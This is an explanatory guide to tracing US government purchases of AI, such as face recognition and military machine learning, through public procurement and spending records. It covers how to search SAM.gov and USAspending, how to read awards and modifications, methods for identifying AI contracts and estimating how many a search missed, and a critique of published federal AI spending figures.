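# Tracking government deployment of AI through public contract and spending records

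## The records governments publish when they buy or fund AI

Governments buy much of their AI from private companies, and these purchases leave records. An agency may publish a forecast of what it plans to buy, then an invitation for offers, then the name of the winning company and the sum the agency has promised to pay. Many countries put these records online. Journalists, campaigners and researchers search them to find out which police forces, border agencies and armies have bought AI, from whom and for how much. According to the Open Contracting Partnership's *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI*, the British government's AI contracts for 2025 had reached £573 million by August, more than in all of 2024, and US federal agencies committed $5.6 billion to AI between 2022 and 2024.

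Buying an AI system is different from deploying it, which means using it in an agency's work. An agency can pay for software and not use it, and officials can use software that their agency never bought. The central question in this kind of tracking is therefore how much anyone can infer about deployment from a purchase. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarised a 2019 workshop at Stanford University whose participants asked how to know which organisations were actively deploying AI. One speaker, Prasanna Tambe, pointed to a large gap between investment and use. Another, Michael Page, had estimated the US government's investment in AI from its transactions, solicitations and budgets, which are still the main sources for this kind of tracking.

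### Before the contract

Suppose a US border agency wants software that compares a photograph of a face with a large collection of images. It first asks Congress for money in a budget request. If Congress agrees, it passes an appropriation, which gives agencies legal authority to take on commitments and make payments for specified purposes, according to the *Glossary* of OMB, the White House budget office. A budget request can reveal a plan a year or more before the agency acts on it, but it seldom names a supplier and may include the software in a broad line for investigative technology without listing it separately.

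The agency may next publish a purchasing forecast. Part 5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchasing, lets agencies release these estimates to help industry plan. A forecast describes the item and the quantity the agency expects to buy in a given quarter or year, and it carries a warning that the estimate does not bind the government. Officials may also post a request for information, which asks companies what they could supply, such as a search tool that an officer could run from a phone. The request is good evidence of what the agency would like to have, but not that the agency will buy it.

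A solicitation is a public notice that says what an agency wants to buy and invites offers. Federal solicitations are posted on SAM.gov, the government's procurement site. The FAR Council's *Part 5* (2025), an interim text that replaces the older rules while the whole regulation is rewritten, requires the notice to include a contact, a code for the type of product, a description, and the specifications or directions for getting them. The specifications are often the most useful pages in the file for working out what a system can do, though they describe what the agency asked for, which may differ from what it gets.

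When an agency concludes that only one company can meet its needs, it writes a sole-source justification, which explains why it is buying without competition. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) did this in 2025 for Clearview AI, which sells face recognition software. ICE posted a notice of its intention on 6 August and gave other companies until 11 August to respond. According to the copy on SamSearch (2025), a private site that republishes federal notices, the contract would run for one year with three optional years, and ICE was not asking for competing quotes. Biometric Update's *ICE prepares sole-source facial recognition deal with Clearview AI* reported that the agency cited the company's "unique proprietary capabilities".

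Justifications can be unusually frank, even about how a system is used, because officials have to argue that switching supplier would be impossible or wasteful. In 2026 ICE wanted to keep the contractor Parsons on a programme that shares biometric screening with foreign police. Biometric Update's *ICE moves to keep Parsons embedded in HSI overseas biometric alert program* reports that, according to the redacted justification, the company's systems were already deployed abroad and would take years and millions of dollars to replace. In another notice, which the site Govly republished, ICE said it had bought iris recognition from BI2 Technologies so that agents could quickly confirm people's identity during field operations.

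These documents are sometimes posted only briefly. BidPulsar's *Sole Source Justification for Test Vehicle to Study Reliability of Materials Use* reproduces a notice about a purchase unrelated to AI, in which an agency cited the older rules for publishing its justification within 14 days of the award and keeping it posted for 30 days. A researcher looking for such a document two months later may need a copy that someone else saved.

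### The award and what follows it

When the agency signs, the company becomes the prime contractor, which means it holds the contract with the government and is named in the award record. Agencies report the award to a federal database, with the date, a short description and two sums of money that readers often confuse.

The smaller sum is usually the obligation, the money the government has legally committed to pay so far. GAO (2005), the audit office of Congress, defines it as "a definite commitment that creates a legal liability of the government". The larger is the ceiling, or potential value, which is the most the government could spend if it took up every option and placed every order. For the Clearview purchase, 404 Media's *ICE Spends Millions on Clearview AI Face Recognition to Find People Assaulting Officers* reported from the record of 5 September 2025 that ICE had awarded $3.75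 million on a contract with a total value of $9,225,000. Yet GovContractFinder's *Investigative Software*, a commercial copy of the award notice, gives the award as approximately $9,225,000. Anyone relying on that page alone would overstate the commitment by almost $5.5 million.

The heading of that notice is also misleading. ICE called the purchase "Investigative Software" there, but in the award record it described the purchase as facial recognition for identifying victims and offenders in child sexual exploitation cases and people who assault officers. The award description explains the purpose in that one sentence and doesn't give the number of users or searches, the source of the images, or any rules on what an officer may do with a match.

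A change to a contract after signature is called a modification. If the imaginary border agency takes up its option for a second year, it records a modification that adds to the obligation. If it cancels part of the work, the new entry may be negative. The Congressional Research Service's *Transforming Government Acquisition Systems* (2013) explains that a negative amount means the agency has withdrawn a commitment, while a zero marks an administrative change. Agencies must report modifications of any size to the award database. They need not post a new public notice for a change within the contract's terms, so a reader who watches only the notices will miss the renewal.

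The purchase may also never have had its own notice. Agencies buy a great deal through indefinite-delivery contracts, which let them place separate orders later, up to a ceiling. The FAR Council's interim text exempts these orders from both advance notices and award notices. An agency could therefore buy face recognition through one order under a general contract for computer services, and the first public record of it might be a line in the award database. The military can also use other transaction agreements (OTAs), which fall outside the normal procurement rules and which it often uses for prototypes. The Congressional Research Service quotes the regulation's definition of a contract action for reporting purposes, which excludes both OTAs and grants.

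Prime contractors often pass work on to other companies. A large technology firm might hold the border agency's contract and pay a smaller company for the matching software. That payment is called a subaward. The duty to report subawards applies to awards made from 1 October 2010, according to Federal Spending Transparency, the project page for the government's spending site. It covers only the first tier, the organisations that the prime recipient pays directly. If the face recognition company is one level further down, it will not appear in federal data, although it sometimes appears in company filings. First-tier data also have gaps and errors. GAO's checks of grant subawards found missing information, impossibly large amounts and probable duplicates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tracking Federal Awards* (2025).

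The last step is payment, which budget officials call an outlay. It can come months after the obligation. Graduate School USA's *Federal Obligations Explained for Government Agencies* gives the example of laptops that an agency orders in August and pays for in the next budget year, after they arrive. In such cases, payment is decent evidence of delivery. But the same guide notes that the government may pay office rent in advance. Agencies can also pay for software subscriptions in advance. ICE has paid the full $3.75 million it obligated for Clearview's software, so the software was probably delivered, but the payment doesn't show how often anyone uses it.

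A grant follows a different path. Most federal grant funding goes to states first, according to the Congressional Research Service. Suppose a county sheriff wants to buy the same software with federal money. A federal agency announces a funding programme, a state applies, and the agency records an award to the state. The state passes part of the money to the county as a subaward, and the county buys the software under its own purchasing rules. The federal record may then show a state capital and a general public safety purpose, while the product's name appears only in a county purchase order. States, local governments and non-profits that spend $1 million or more in federal grants in a year must also file an audit of their expenditures. The public can search these audits by organisation or grant programme.

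### The missing contract, and what the records are for

The largest gap in these records is the text of the contract. A database entry gives fields such as vendor, date and amount. The terms on who may use the software, what data the company keeps and how well the system has to perform are in the contract and its attachments. The United States had no central database of those documents when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the matter in 2013.

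Federal officials had twice considered building a system for posting contracts online. In 2003 the General Services Administration, which runs the federal procurement sites, set up a working group on the idea. The group worried about staffing costs, legal challenges and the accidental release of sensitive information, and concluded that it lacked the data to justify a system. In 2010 three agencies asked the public how they might post contracts without exposing companies' confidential information, then withdrew the idea. They reasoned that existing sites already carried some of the information, and that most of the rest was either standard terms or sensitive material that people could request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The act lets anyone ask a federal agency for documents it has not published, though the agency may black out passages before releasing them.

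The stated purposes of the notices in *Part 5* are to increase competition, broaden industry participation and help small businesses find work. A notice meets these purposes if it lets a rival company decide whether to bid, even if a member of the public could not tell from it what the software will do to travellers at a checkpoint.

USAspending grew out of the Federal Funding Accountability and Transparency Act of 2006, which required a free, searchable website of federal contracts, grants and loans above $25,000. The Digital Accountability and Transparency Act of 2014 moved the site to the Treasury and added data on actual expenditure. According to the Treasury, the 2014 act also aimed to set common data standards and link individual awards to the programmes that fund them. Supporters also saw spending data as a way to detect fraud, waste and abuse. Agencies generally have 30 days to report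 an award, though Defense Department data typically take about 90.

Both systems have fields for the type of product and the place where the work happens because buyers and auditors need them, but nobody designed either system to track a technology. For example, an auditor checking whether ICE paid the right company the right amount doesn't need to know how many faces ICE agents searched.

The rules are also being revised. The FAR Council's June 2026 proposal, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), would keep the notices that statutes require and drop the section on purchasing forecasts. The same-day public announcement of awards above $5.5 million, which is now mandatory, would become optional. Two more packages of proposed rules were still to come, according to the White House's *OMB Advances Revolutionary FAR Overhaul with Formal Publication of Regulatory Changes* (2026).

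### From interest to effect

Much of the confusion in reports on government AI comes from claiming more than the document supports. This section distinguishes five claims, each harder to establish than the one before.

| Claim | What it means for the border agency | Records that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | The agency is considering face recognition | Budget request, forecast, request for information, solicitation |
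| Purchase | It has legally committed money to a supplier | Award, order, modification |
| Delivery | It has received the software or working access to it | Acceptance papers, invoices, some payments |
| Use | Officers run searches with it in their work | Usage logs, internal policies, court testimony, some sole-source justifications |
| Effect | Searches change what happens to people, such as who gets arrested | Court files, audits, complaints |

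Most published procurement records show that an agency was interested in a product or bought it. In the Clearview case, the August notice establishes interest and the September award establishes purchase. ICE said the software was for child exploitation and assault cases, but it would take other evidence to find out whether agents kept to those cases. A more specific notice can have the same limitation. SamSearch's *Facial Recognition Software Licenses* (2026) records that in February 2026 US Customs and Border Protection announced that it planned to negotiate a contract with Clearview for fifteen licences for Border Patrol intelligence agents. The number of licences roughly limits how many people could hold an account at one time, but not how many travellers or migrants those people might look up.

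An agency with no AI contract in its own name may still be using AI every day. The Open Contracting Partnership spoke to more than fifty practitioners and experts and found that agencies also get AI through free pilots, grants, academic partnerships and new features in software they already own. Central technology offices increasingly buy licences for a whole government and leave each agency to decide what to do with them.

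## Searching US federal contract records

A search for a federal AI purchase usually starts with little information, perhaps a company's name and the agency that seems to be its customer. The first thing to find is the contract number, which agencies put on the award and every modification. According to Federal Spending Transparency, it also appears on every subaward that a prime contractor reports.

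### From a name to a contract number

Forecasts come earliest, and agencies mostly publish them on their own sites. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the parent of ICE and Customs and Border Protection, used the Acquisition Planning Forecast System. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *DHS sunsets its Acquisition Planning Forecast System* that the public first learned from DHS planning documents that ICE wanted to buy electric-shock gloves and robot dogs. DHS stopped adding forecasts to the site on 30 October 2026. A DHS official told Wilkinson that forecasts would not be viewable during the move to a replacement, and that subscribers' alerts would resume on 9 December. The watchdog group American Oversight asked DHS to keep past forecasts available.

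Solicitations are on SAM.gov, under contract opportunities, not on USAspending. According to the software vendor Cleat, SAM.gov also has special notices, award notices and "sources sought" notices, which agencies use to find out which companies could do a job. It's worth searching all of these, including archived ones, because an agency that plans to buy from one company may never post an ordinary solicitation.

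To find contract awards, a user signs in to SAM.gov and searches by keyword, agency or the company's legal name. Subcontract reports have a separate search on the site's *Contracting* page. For more precise searches, a computer program can request records directly through an application programming interface (API). The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs SAM.gov, lists dozens of search fields in its guide, *Contract Awards API*. The fields below are the most useful for following a purchase.

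| Search field | What to enter | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| `solicitationID` | The number on the solicitation | Awards that came out of it |
| `piid` | The contract or order number | The award and its modifications |
| `referencedIdvPiid` | The number of an indefinite-delivery contract or similar agreement | Orders under that agreement |
| `awardeeUniqueEntityId` | The company's 12-character federal identifier | Awards to that registered company |
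| `contractingSubtierCode` | The code of the agency that signs | Purchases that agency handled |
| `fundingSubtierCode` | The code of the agency that pays | Purchases another agency may have handled for it |

The last two fields can give quite different results because agencies often buy through one another. A search limited to the signing agency would miss, for example, anything a border agency pays for through another agency's contract.

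To link a solicitation to its award, a researcher searches for the solicitation number and notes the contract number in the result. If the search finds nothing, the buyer may have left the solicitation field blank or placed an order under an older contract. The researcher can then search by the company's identifier and a range of signing dates. Searching for the contract number brings up the original award, which has modification number 0, and each later change.

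One sample record in the guide, for the US Marshals Service, lists contract number DJM17D24D0024, modification number 13, parent agreement number DJM15A32V0007, and "funding only action" as the reason for the change. These fields show that the entry concerns money on an existing award, not a new purchase. Some older order numbers are not unique, so a reader may also need the parent agreement's number.

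### Adding up the money and downloading in bulk

Each record has one field for the money that a single action obligated and another for the running total. Adding up the running totals counts the same money more than once. If an agency commits $3 million at signature, adds $1 million a year later and then withdraws $500,000, the three actions add up to $3.5 million. The running totals are $3 million, $4 million and $3.5 million, which add up to $10.5 million. Researchers can check their sum with a GSA search on the contract number, which can return the number of records and the total obligated, including orders under an indefinite-delivery contract.

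Ceilings need even more care. The guide's longest sample is a 2015 NASA agreement with a computer reseller, Alvarez & Associates. Its potential value is $20 billion, but its obligation is zero because agencies commit money only when they place orders. The record also marks the agreement as one of several in the same programme, so adding up their ceilings would give a very large total that nobody planned to spend.

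The interface returns at most 100 records per page. A member of the public with no official role on SAM.gov gets ten requests a day, enough for 1,000 records. The bulk option takes one request to prepare a CSV or JSON file of up to a million records and another to download it. Users can split larger searches by agency and date. SAM.gov's Data Bank also has contract reports for download.

USAspending has its own interface and offers downloads. According to Cleat, USAspending's full record for an award includes the transactions and subawards. It is often the easier place to start for someone who already has a contract number.

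### How a record reaches the public

The contracting officer enters the contract's details in the agency's contract-writing software, which sends them to the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS), the central database of federal contract actions. Users reach FPDS through what GSA now calls the SAM Contract Awards Management portal. The records appear in SAM.gov's search and also go to the Treasury, which combines them with spending data for USAspending. According to the Defense Department's inspector general, agencies supply the spending data by uploading three files from their financial systems to the DATA Act Broker, a Treasury program. The two sets of data don't always match, so a payment missing from USAspending may only mean a failed match. GAO recommended that the Treasury regularly tell agencies about records it could not link.

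The public records omit a good deal, including the contract itself, which stays with the agency. Agencies don't have to individually report purchases at or below the micro-purchase threshold, which for most purchases has been $15,000 since 1 October 2025 and was $10,000 before that. A police unit inside a federal agency could therefore buy a $12,000 subscription to an AI transcription tool with a government payment card without creating an award record. The records also exclude classified contracts and show military awards only after 90 days. GAO has found that agencies report other transaction agreements inconsistently.

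The description of what the agency bought has also become shorter. In June 2019 GSA cut the maximum length from 4,000 characters to 250, to stop officials from pasting in long passages of the contract. GAO reported that NASA officials objected because they used the long descriptions to find suppliers. The change also made AI products harder to find, since a long extract is more likely to mention a face recognition tool bought under a general computer services contract.

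### The 2026 move to SAM.gov

For years people searched FPDS through ezSearch, a page on its public website. GSA moved the reporting tools to SAM.gov in 2020 and added a copy of the search there on 25 July 2025. GSA's *FPDS Modernization Happening on July 25, 2025* (2025) described search results as available to anyone. GSA closed ezSearch on 24 February 2026. The underlying database is still in use, but GSA has told GAO that it expects to retire FPDS completely in fiscal year 2029.

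The new award search requires a SAM.gov account, which is free and needs no special role. GSA's *FPDS.gov Decommissions on February 24, 2026* (2026) notes that people who don't want an account can still use USAspending. It also states that all FPDS.gov data is now in SAM.gov, but GSA's transition page, *Contract Awards in SAM.gov*, says that NASA-specific awards have not moved and that users can get them from the Data Bank or the FPDS advanced search.

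The most serious loss for anyone tracking AI is the ability to search by the description of what an agency was buying, which the old bulk feed, called the Atom feed, allowed. GSA's *FPDS Atom Feed vs SAM Contract API* (2025) lists the description among three search fields that the new interface does not support. The other two are the names of the contracting and funding offices, which users can replace with codes. The new interface has a general free-text search, but it is wise to test it on an award whose description is already known before trusting an empty result. The records still contain the descriptions, so a more reliable method is to download all of an agency's awards for a period and search the text locally.

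The new interface also improves on the old feed by producing CSV files and being able to return recently deleted records. Another improvement is that SAM.gov's search page accepts partial terms.

It is less clear whether or when the old feed ended. GSA said in February that it would retire the feed in the summer. *FPDS Sunset*, a customer notice from the spending-data vendor GovSpend, gave the date as 31 July. But *Contract Awards Data and Searching Now in SAM.gov* (2026), an official announcement updated on 11 August, still put the retirement "later in FY 2026". That fiscal year ended on 30 September, so GSA's deadline has passed, but the feed may still be running. Anyone whose software still uses it can check by comparing its newest records with SAM.gov's. If the feed has stopped updating, an agency could wrongly appear to have stopped buying.

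### Reading one Army award

Under contract W911QX25C0002, the Army pays ECS Federal, a Virginia technology company, to work on AI. The entries below come from Govly's commercial copy of the record, *ECS Federal Secures AI Research Contract Modification from Army*.

| Field | Entry | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Contract number | W911QX25C0002 | The Army office, the fiscal year (2025) and the type: C is a stand-alone contract |
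| Company | ECS Federal, LLC | Who signed, but not who else does the work |
| Award amount | $85,331,401.20 | Money committed so far, provided the label means total obligations |
| Ceiling | $97,637,874.98 | The most the Army could spend under the contract as it then stood |
| Period | 30 January 2025 to 24 September 2026 | The planned dates of the work, not the date any system entered service |
| Industry code | 541715 | Research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences |
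| Place of work | Mainly Fairfax, Virginia | Where the company works, not where soldiers use the results |
| Description | Research, development, modification, deployment, operation and maintenance of AI and machine learning models | The kinds of work the Army was paying for |

The description is unusually helpful because it covers deployment and operation, while many research contracts end with a prototype or a report. This suggests that the Army at least meant to use the models. By the time of this entry, the Army had committed about 87 percent of the contract's ceiling. It was funding the work in instalments, so the company was probably doing the work. The record doesn't identify a model, a military unit or a mission. In the terms used earlier for the border agency, the record proves a purchase and gives some support to delivery, but a claim of use would need another source.

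The copy also has a mistake, because Govly's summary gives the period of work as more than three years while the dates on the same page cover just under 20 months. The page concerns a modification that added funding, so counting it as a new $85 million contract would be wrong. The official record is the one to cite, and it also has fields that the copy leaves out, including the solicitation number, the number of offers and the agency that provided the money.

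That last field may matter here. In September 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US military and intelligence services, gave ECS Federal a contract called Canyonlands, worth up to $104.3 million. According to the award notice, reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *NGA posts ECS Federal award details for $104M CANYONLANDS GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Canyonlands continues research the NGA had been funding through an Army Research Lab contract called Runway. Someone searching only for contracts the NGA had signed would have missed the earlier work. Contract W911QX25C0002 may be Runway, since the supplier is the same and the dates fit, but confirming this would take a document with both the name and the number.

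The company has since changed its name as well. GovConWire's *Everforth ECS Secures $115M Army Contract for AI & Machine Learning R&D* reports a $115.5 million Army award to Everforth ECS, formerly ECS Federal, for work through 2029. A search for the old name could miss this award. The federal identifier in the NGA notice, XYB4JU4PA6T4, is a more reliable search term as long as the company keeps the same registration.

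### Errors in the records

Agencies are supposed to check their contract data every year and certify the results in a report to OMB. GAO's *Federal Spending Transparency* (2025) could confirm that only 36 of the 70 agencies that reported contracts for fiscal year 2023 had completed the report. Another 23 had not completed one, and 11 did not answer GAO's request for a copy. These 34 agencies accounted for only about 0.26 percent of that year's contract obligations, or almost $2 billion of $759.2 billion.

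The problems at agencies that did file are more relevant to AI because those agencies include the biggest buyers. Of the 24 reports GAO reviewed, 19 had missed OMB's deadline and two did not certify that staff had entered data on time. GAO also found that the Navy and the Department of Veterans Affairs needed better procedures for tracing the causes of errors. By August 2026, OMB had not acted on any of the five recommendations GAO made to it.

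An earlier GAO audit, in 2019, compared 405 budget and award transactions from USAspending with agencies' own files. It estimated that 90 to 93 percent of the data was accurate, but that only 24 to 34 percent of award transactions were accurate in every field. The second figure is much lower because each award has many fields. If each of 35 fields had an independent 8 percent chance of being wrong, only about one record in twenty would be free of errors. The actual share of error-free records was higher because the errors were concentrated in certain fields.

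The description was one of those fields. GAO estimated that in 24 to 35 percent of awards, it conflicted with agency files or failed to meet the standard of a brief statement of purpose. Some entries were incomprehensible to outsiders, such as the Defense Department's "4542874050!TRBO REGION 1", which gave the part number of a medical supply item and a region of the country. Homeland Security's entry for a change to an information technology contract, "de-obligate excess funds and closeout", was readable but didn't say what the contract was for. DHS officials said this was normal practice, because the text was meant to explain the change.

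A keyword search would miss both entries, since neither contains a word that anyone would look for. For an entry like the DHS one, a researcher can go back to modification 0, which should give the original purpose. USAspending has made this easier since July 2022, when the Treasury began to label the original description separately from those of later transactions, according to GAO.

Downloaded data needs cleaning before anyone counts it, and a September 2026 audit by GAO is a good model. DHS had listed 521 contracts on its website as terminated for convenience in 2025. The auditors compared the list with FPDS and removed 44 duplicates and two contracts that did not fit the category. They also removed 45 indefinite-delivery contracts and similar agreements, because the money is committed through the orders placed under them. Then they added eight contracts that DHS had missed, which left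 438.

DHS had also claimed that the terminations could avoid $10.5 billion in costs. Nearly $10 billion of that came from 30 indefinite-delivery contracts for computer equipment and services, and the estimate counted the maximum DHS could have spent. In fiscal year 2025 the department committed over $1.7 billion to meet the same needs through other contracts.

### Saving copies

Old records can still change. The NASA agreement in GSA's guide dates from April 2015, but an administrator's account last modified its record in January 2025. Deleted contracts stay available through the interface for only six months.

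It is best to save a record the day it is found, including the page and every attachment for a notice, or the full data file for an award, with the contract number, modification number and download date. The Internet Archive's public web crawler cannot sign in to SAM.gov, so a saved link to an award search there is a poor substitute for the file. A link to the same award on USAspending gives readers a version they can open without an account. Before publishing, a researcher can download the record again and compare its last-modified date with the saved copy's.

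## Deciding which contracts involve AI and what they are worth

After downloading an agency's awards, a researcher still has to work out which ones involve AI, and estimates of federal AI spending depend heavily on the method. Two organisations using the same federal database estimated the value of AI contracts in 2022 to 2024 at about $1.9 billion and $5.6 billion. Both estimates could be right, since the organisations may have looked for different things and counted the money differently.

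### Ways of finding AI contracts

The simplest method is to search contract descriptions for keywords. In *Tracking Industry in Government Contracts*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used data from the company Govini and found 806 contracts that explicitly mentioned artificial intelligence or machine learning. They were worth about $536 million since 2005, and agencies spent over half of that in 2022. CSET thought its figure was probably too low, because agencies also buy analytic services that include AI as only one component, and the contract descriptions may not mention it.

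A search for "artificial intelligence" would miss ICE's 2025 purchase from Clearview AI, which the agency described as facial recognition. Adding "facial recognition" to the search terms would catch that contract, but the list would also need terms such as "iris matching", "licence plate reader" and "speech to text". It would need regular updating too, because the terms for a technology often shift as the field develops, as CSET warned in an earlier study with Govini. A list from 2018 would probably not include "large language model".

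Short keywords can match contracts that have nothing to do with artificial intelligence. The letters "AI" can stand for American Indian or avian influenza, and a search that ignores word boundaries will also find them in "maintenance" and "repair". They also appear in company names. Brookings' *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government* covered contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. The vendor with the most contracts was AI Solutions, with 56 from NASA and 10 from the Defense Department. This is almost certainly a.i. solutions, a spaceflight engineering firm near a NASA centre in Maryland. According to the firm's *Who We Are*, its founder released software for calculating spacecraft trajectories in 1992 and incorporated the business under its present name in 1996.

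The runner-up, AI Signal Research, began by analysing vibrations in the Space Shuttle's main engine, according to Huntsville Chamber's *AI Signal Research, Inc*. The company now does some AI work. Its entry in Alabama AI Task Force's *AI Signal Research Inc (ASRI)* mentions helping customers plan for AI and using AI to prepare proposals. So a match on its name could occasionally, by luck, identify a contract that does involve AI.

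Every contract is supposed to have an industry code, but there is no code for AI, so the codes don't solve the problem of wording. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), the third Brookings report, puts 98 percent of federal AI spending in two groups of codes. One is professional, scientific and technical services, which also includes law firms and vets. The other is information, which includes publishers and telephone companies. Codes are also often missing, as they were for 107 of the 663 contracts in the first Brookings report. They are more useful for narrowing a search than for deciding what counts as AI. For example, a researcher could use them to set aside building repairs before reading the remaining contracts.

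A third approach is to look for particular companies and products. CSET found 54 contracts with DataRobot, which sells a platform for building and monitoring AI models. A list of such specialists catches purchases with vague descriptions, but it misses new companies and any sale through a reseller. The approach works less well for companies that sell many things. CSET found 827 contracts that mentioned Microsoft's Azure, a cloud platform that includes machine learning tools, but some of those agencies may only have wanted file storage.

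The DataRobot contracts also show why it helps to report both the number of contracts and their value. The Defense Department had twice as many as Homeland Security, but Homeland Security's recorded spending was seven times higher. This may be partly because Defense contracts were more likely to have no payment amount.

### Adding a language model

A classifier is a program that assigns each description to a category, such as "AI" or "not AI". The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), combines classifiers with keywords. The researchers first compiled a dictionary of AI expressions, including core terms from a vocabulary published in 2021. They expanded it with Word2Vec, a program that learns which words appear in similar contexts, and reviewed its suggestions by hand. Then they searched federal contracts and grants for those expressions.

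Next they ran the matches through BERTopic, which groups texts by subject, and DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, to estimate how likely each award was to concern a particular AI topic. People reviewed every award that scored below 20 percent and all the high-value ones, and the rest went into the total.

The language model only receives awards that the dictionary has already found, so it can help remove the spaceflight firm's contracts but can't recover a purchase of "investigative software" that the dictionary missed. The threshold is also low, so a small award with a score of 25 percent would enter the total without anyone reading it.

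The alternative is to have a language model read every description. It could recognise DataRobot or face matching without anyone listing them in advance. But the 250-character limit on descriptions would often leave the model with little information, and it might label anything from a well-known AI company as AI. Researchers would need to check a sample of its answers by hand, including the contracts it rejected, and keep the exact model version and instructions so that others could repeat the search.

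Some contracts involve AI that even a careful reading of the description would not reveal. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes software that GSA bought to track building and equipment maintenance. The vendor added a customer service chatbot that GSA had not asked for. A description based on what the agency wanted would mention maintenance and give a reader no reason to suspect AI.

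GAO's auditors started with sources other than contract descriptions. For civilian agencies, they used news reports and AI use case inventories, the lists of AI uses that most of these agencies must publish each year, and then asked officials whether each use involved a contract. For the Defense Department, which doesn't have to publish an inventory, they used a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. They chose 13 AI acquisitions, which turned out to involve 44 contracts and agreements, so the number of contracts is a poor measure of the number of AI systems.

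### Estimating what a search missed

Precision and recall measure how well a search finds AI contracts. Precision is the share of the contracts it returns that involve AI, and recall is the share of all AI contracts that it returns. Suppose 200 of an agency's contracts involve AI, and a keyword search returns 150 contracts, of which 120 involve AI. The search's precision is 120 divided by 150, or 80 percent, and its recall is 120 divided by 200, or 60 percent.

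Precision is easy to measure, since a researcher can read the 150 results. Recall is harder because in practice nobody knows the total number of AI contracts, which is 200 here. A researcher can estimate how many the search missed by reading a random sample of the 9,850 contracts it rejected. If a sample of 500 contains four AI contracts, all the rejected contracts together should include about 79. With only four hits, though, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 200. Because AI contracts are so rare, a precise estimate would require reading thousands of contracts.

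A second list can help. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Say the first list is the 120 correct results from the keyword search, and the second is 90 AI contracts that someone found through inventories and news reports. If 54 contracts are on both lists, the estimated total is:

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) ÷ overlap = (120 × 90) ÷ 54 = 200

The keyword search found 54 of the 90 contracts on the second list, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of all AI contracts, its 120 results imply a total of 200. The two lists together contain 156 different contracts, so about 44 would be on neither list.

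The researcher first has to remove false matches from both lists and link the records correctly. If inconsistent contract numbers caused the researcher to miss nine of the 54 overlaps, the estimate would rise to 240.

The calculation also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make an AI contract more likely to be on the other. This is often untrue. Suppose that 100 of the 200 contracts have clear descriptions and 100 have vague ones. The keyword search finds 90 of the clear ones and 30 of the vague ones. The second list has 70 clear and 20 vague, perhaps because journalists also rely on descriptions. Each list is as long as before, but the expected overlap is now 69 contracts, of which 63 are clear and 6 are vague. The formula gives (120 × 90) ÷ 69, or about 157. By that estimate, the two lists missed about 16 contracts, but they actually missed 59.

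A researcher can test for this by checking whether the keyword search does equally well on different parts of the second list. Here it found 63 of the 70 clear contracts but only 6 of the 20 vague ones, so the assumption fails. Applying the formula to each group separately gives (90 × 70) ÷ 63 = 100 and (30 × 20) ÷ 6 = 100, which add up to the correct total of 200. Splitting real data by agency, year and contract size would also be sensible, though small overlaps make the results unstable.

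The Brookings and Stanford lists would make a bad pair because both start from words in contract descriptions. It would be better to pair a keyword list with one built like GAO's, but the estimate would still cover only contracts that could have appeared on both lists, which excludes secret ones.

### The Brookings figures

The most widely repeated figures for growth in federal AI spending come from the Brookings series. It covers contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description, taken from a database of federal awards maintained by the company Leadership Connect. The table gives the three batches as Denford and colleagues present them, with the last column calculated from their totals.

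| Batch | Period | Contracts | Obligated | Potential value | Obligated as share of potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | October 2016 to January 2022 | 472 | $261 million | $355 million | 74% |
| 2024 | January 2022 to September 2023 | 489 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 15% |
| 2026 | September 2023 to March 2026 | 1,743 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 8% |

On these figures, obligations rose 966 percent and potential value rose 1,912 percent between the last two batches. The Defense Department held 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts in the latest batch and 98.9 percent of the batch's potential value.

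The batches, however, cover different lengths of time, about 64, 20 and 30 months, so contracts had 50% more time to accumulate in the last batch than in the one before it. The latest batch consists of contracts that agencies signed over two and a half years, some of which may run for many more, yet Denford and colleagues call it "the 2026 budget", a term for planned spending over a set period. *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, a later article by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, goes further and describes the change as a surge in spending "in just two years".

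The dates of the batches are also uncertain. The second report, *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024), says that the first batch ran to August 2022 and the second covered only the following year. *Brookings Institution Issues Analysis of Federal AI Spending* (Edwards, 2022) discussed the first report in late September 2022, so the first batch could have ended either in August or on the date in the table. If the second batch covered 12 months, agencies signed about 41 AI contracts a month in that period and 58 a month in the latest batch, an increase of around 40 percent. If the dates in the table are right, the monthly number more than doubled.

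In their 2024 figures, Larson and colleagues counted 657 Defense Department contracts, up from 254, but the new batch had only 489 contracts in total. The 657 must therefore include contracts from the first batch, and the two batches together would total 961.

The $675 million is probably cumulative too, which would mean it includes the first batch's $261 million and leaves $414 million for new contracts. Larson and colleagues reported $383 million in obligations on new contracts in the two main industry groups. That is 93 percent of $414 million but only 57 percent of $675 million, and the higher share fits much better with the report's description of a market concentrated in those groups.

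The 2026 count doesn't seem to be cumulative, since it includes 71 NASA contracts and the 2024 count had 115. The headline growth rate may therefore compare a running total with a single batch. Monthly obligations grew between fourfold and twelvefold from the second batch to the third, depending on which dates are right and whether the $675 million is cumulative. Growth was large in every case, but the data don't support a figure nearly as precise as 966 percent.

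Other figures in these reports are also inconsistent. The first report counted 663 contracts and over $1 billion in spending, but the two later reports give the same batch as 472 contracts and $261 million, without explaining the change. The 2026 report repeats the 2024 dollar figures for industry groups, and the obligations among them add up to about 5 percent of the new total. It also says that potential Defense spending rose by 1,605 percent, from $4.3 billion to $90.7 billion, but the increase between those two amounts is about 2,000 percent.

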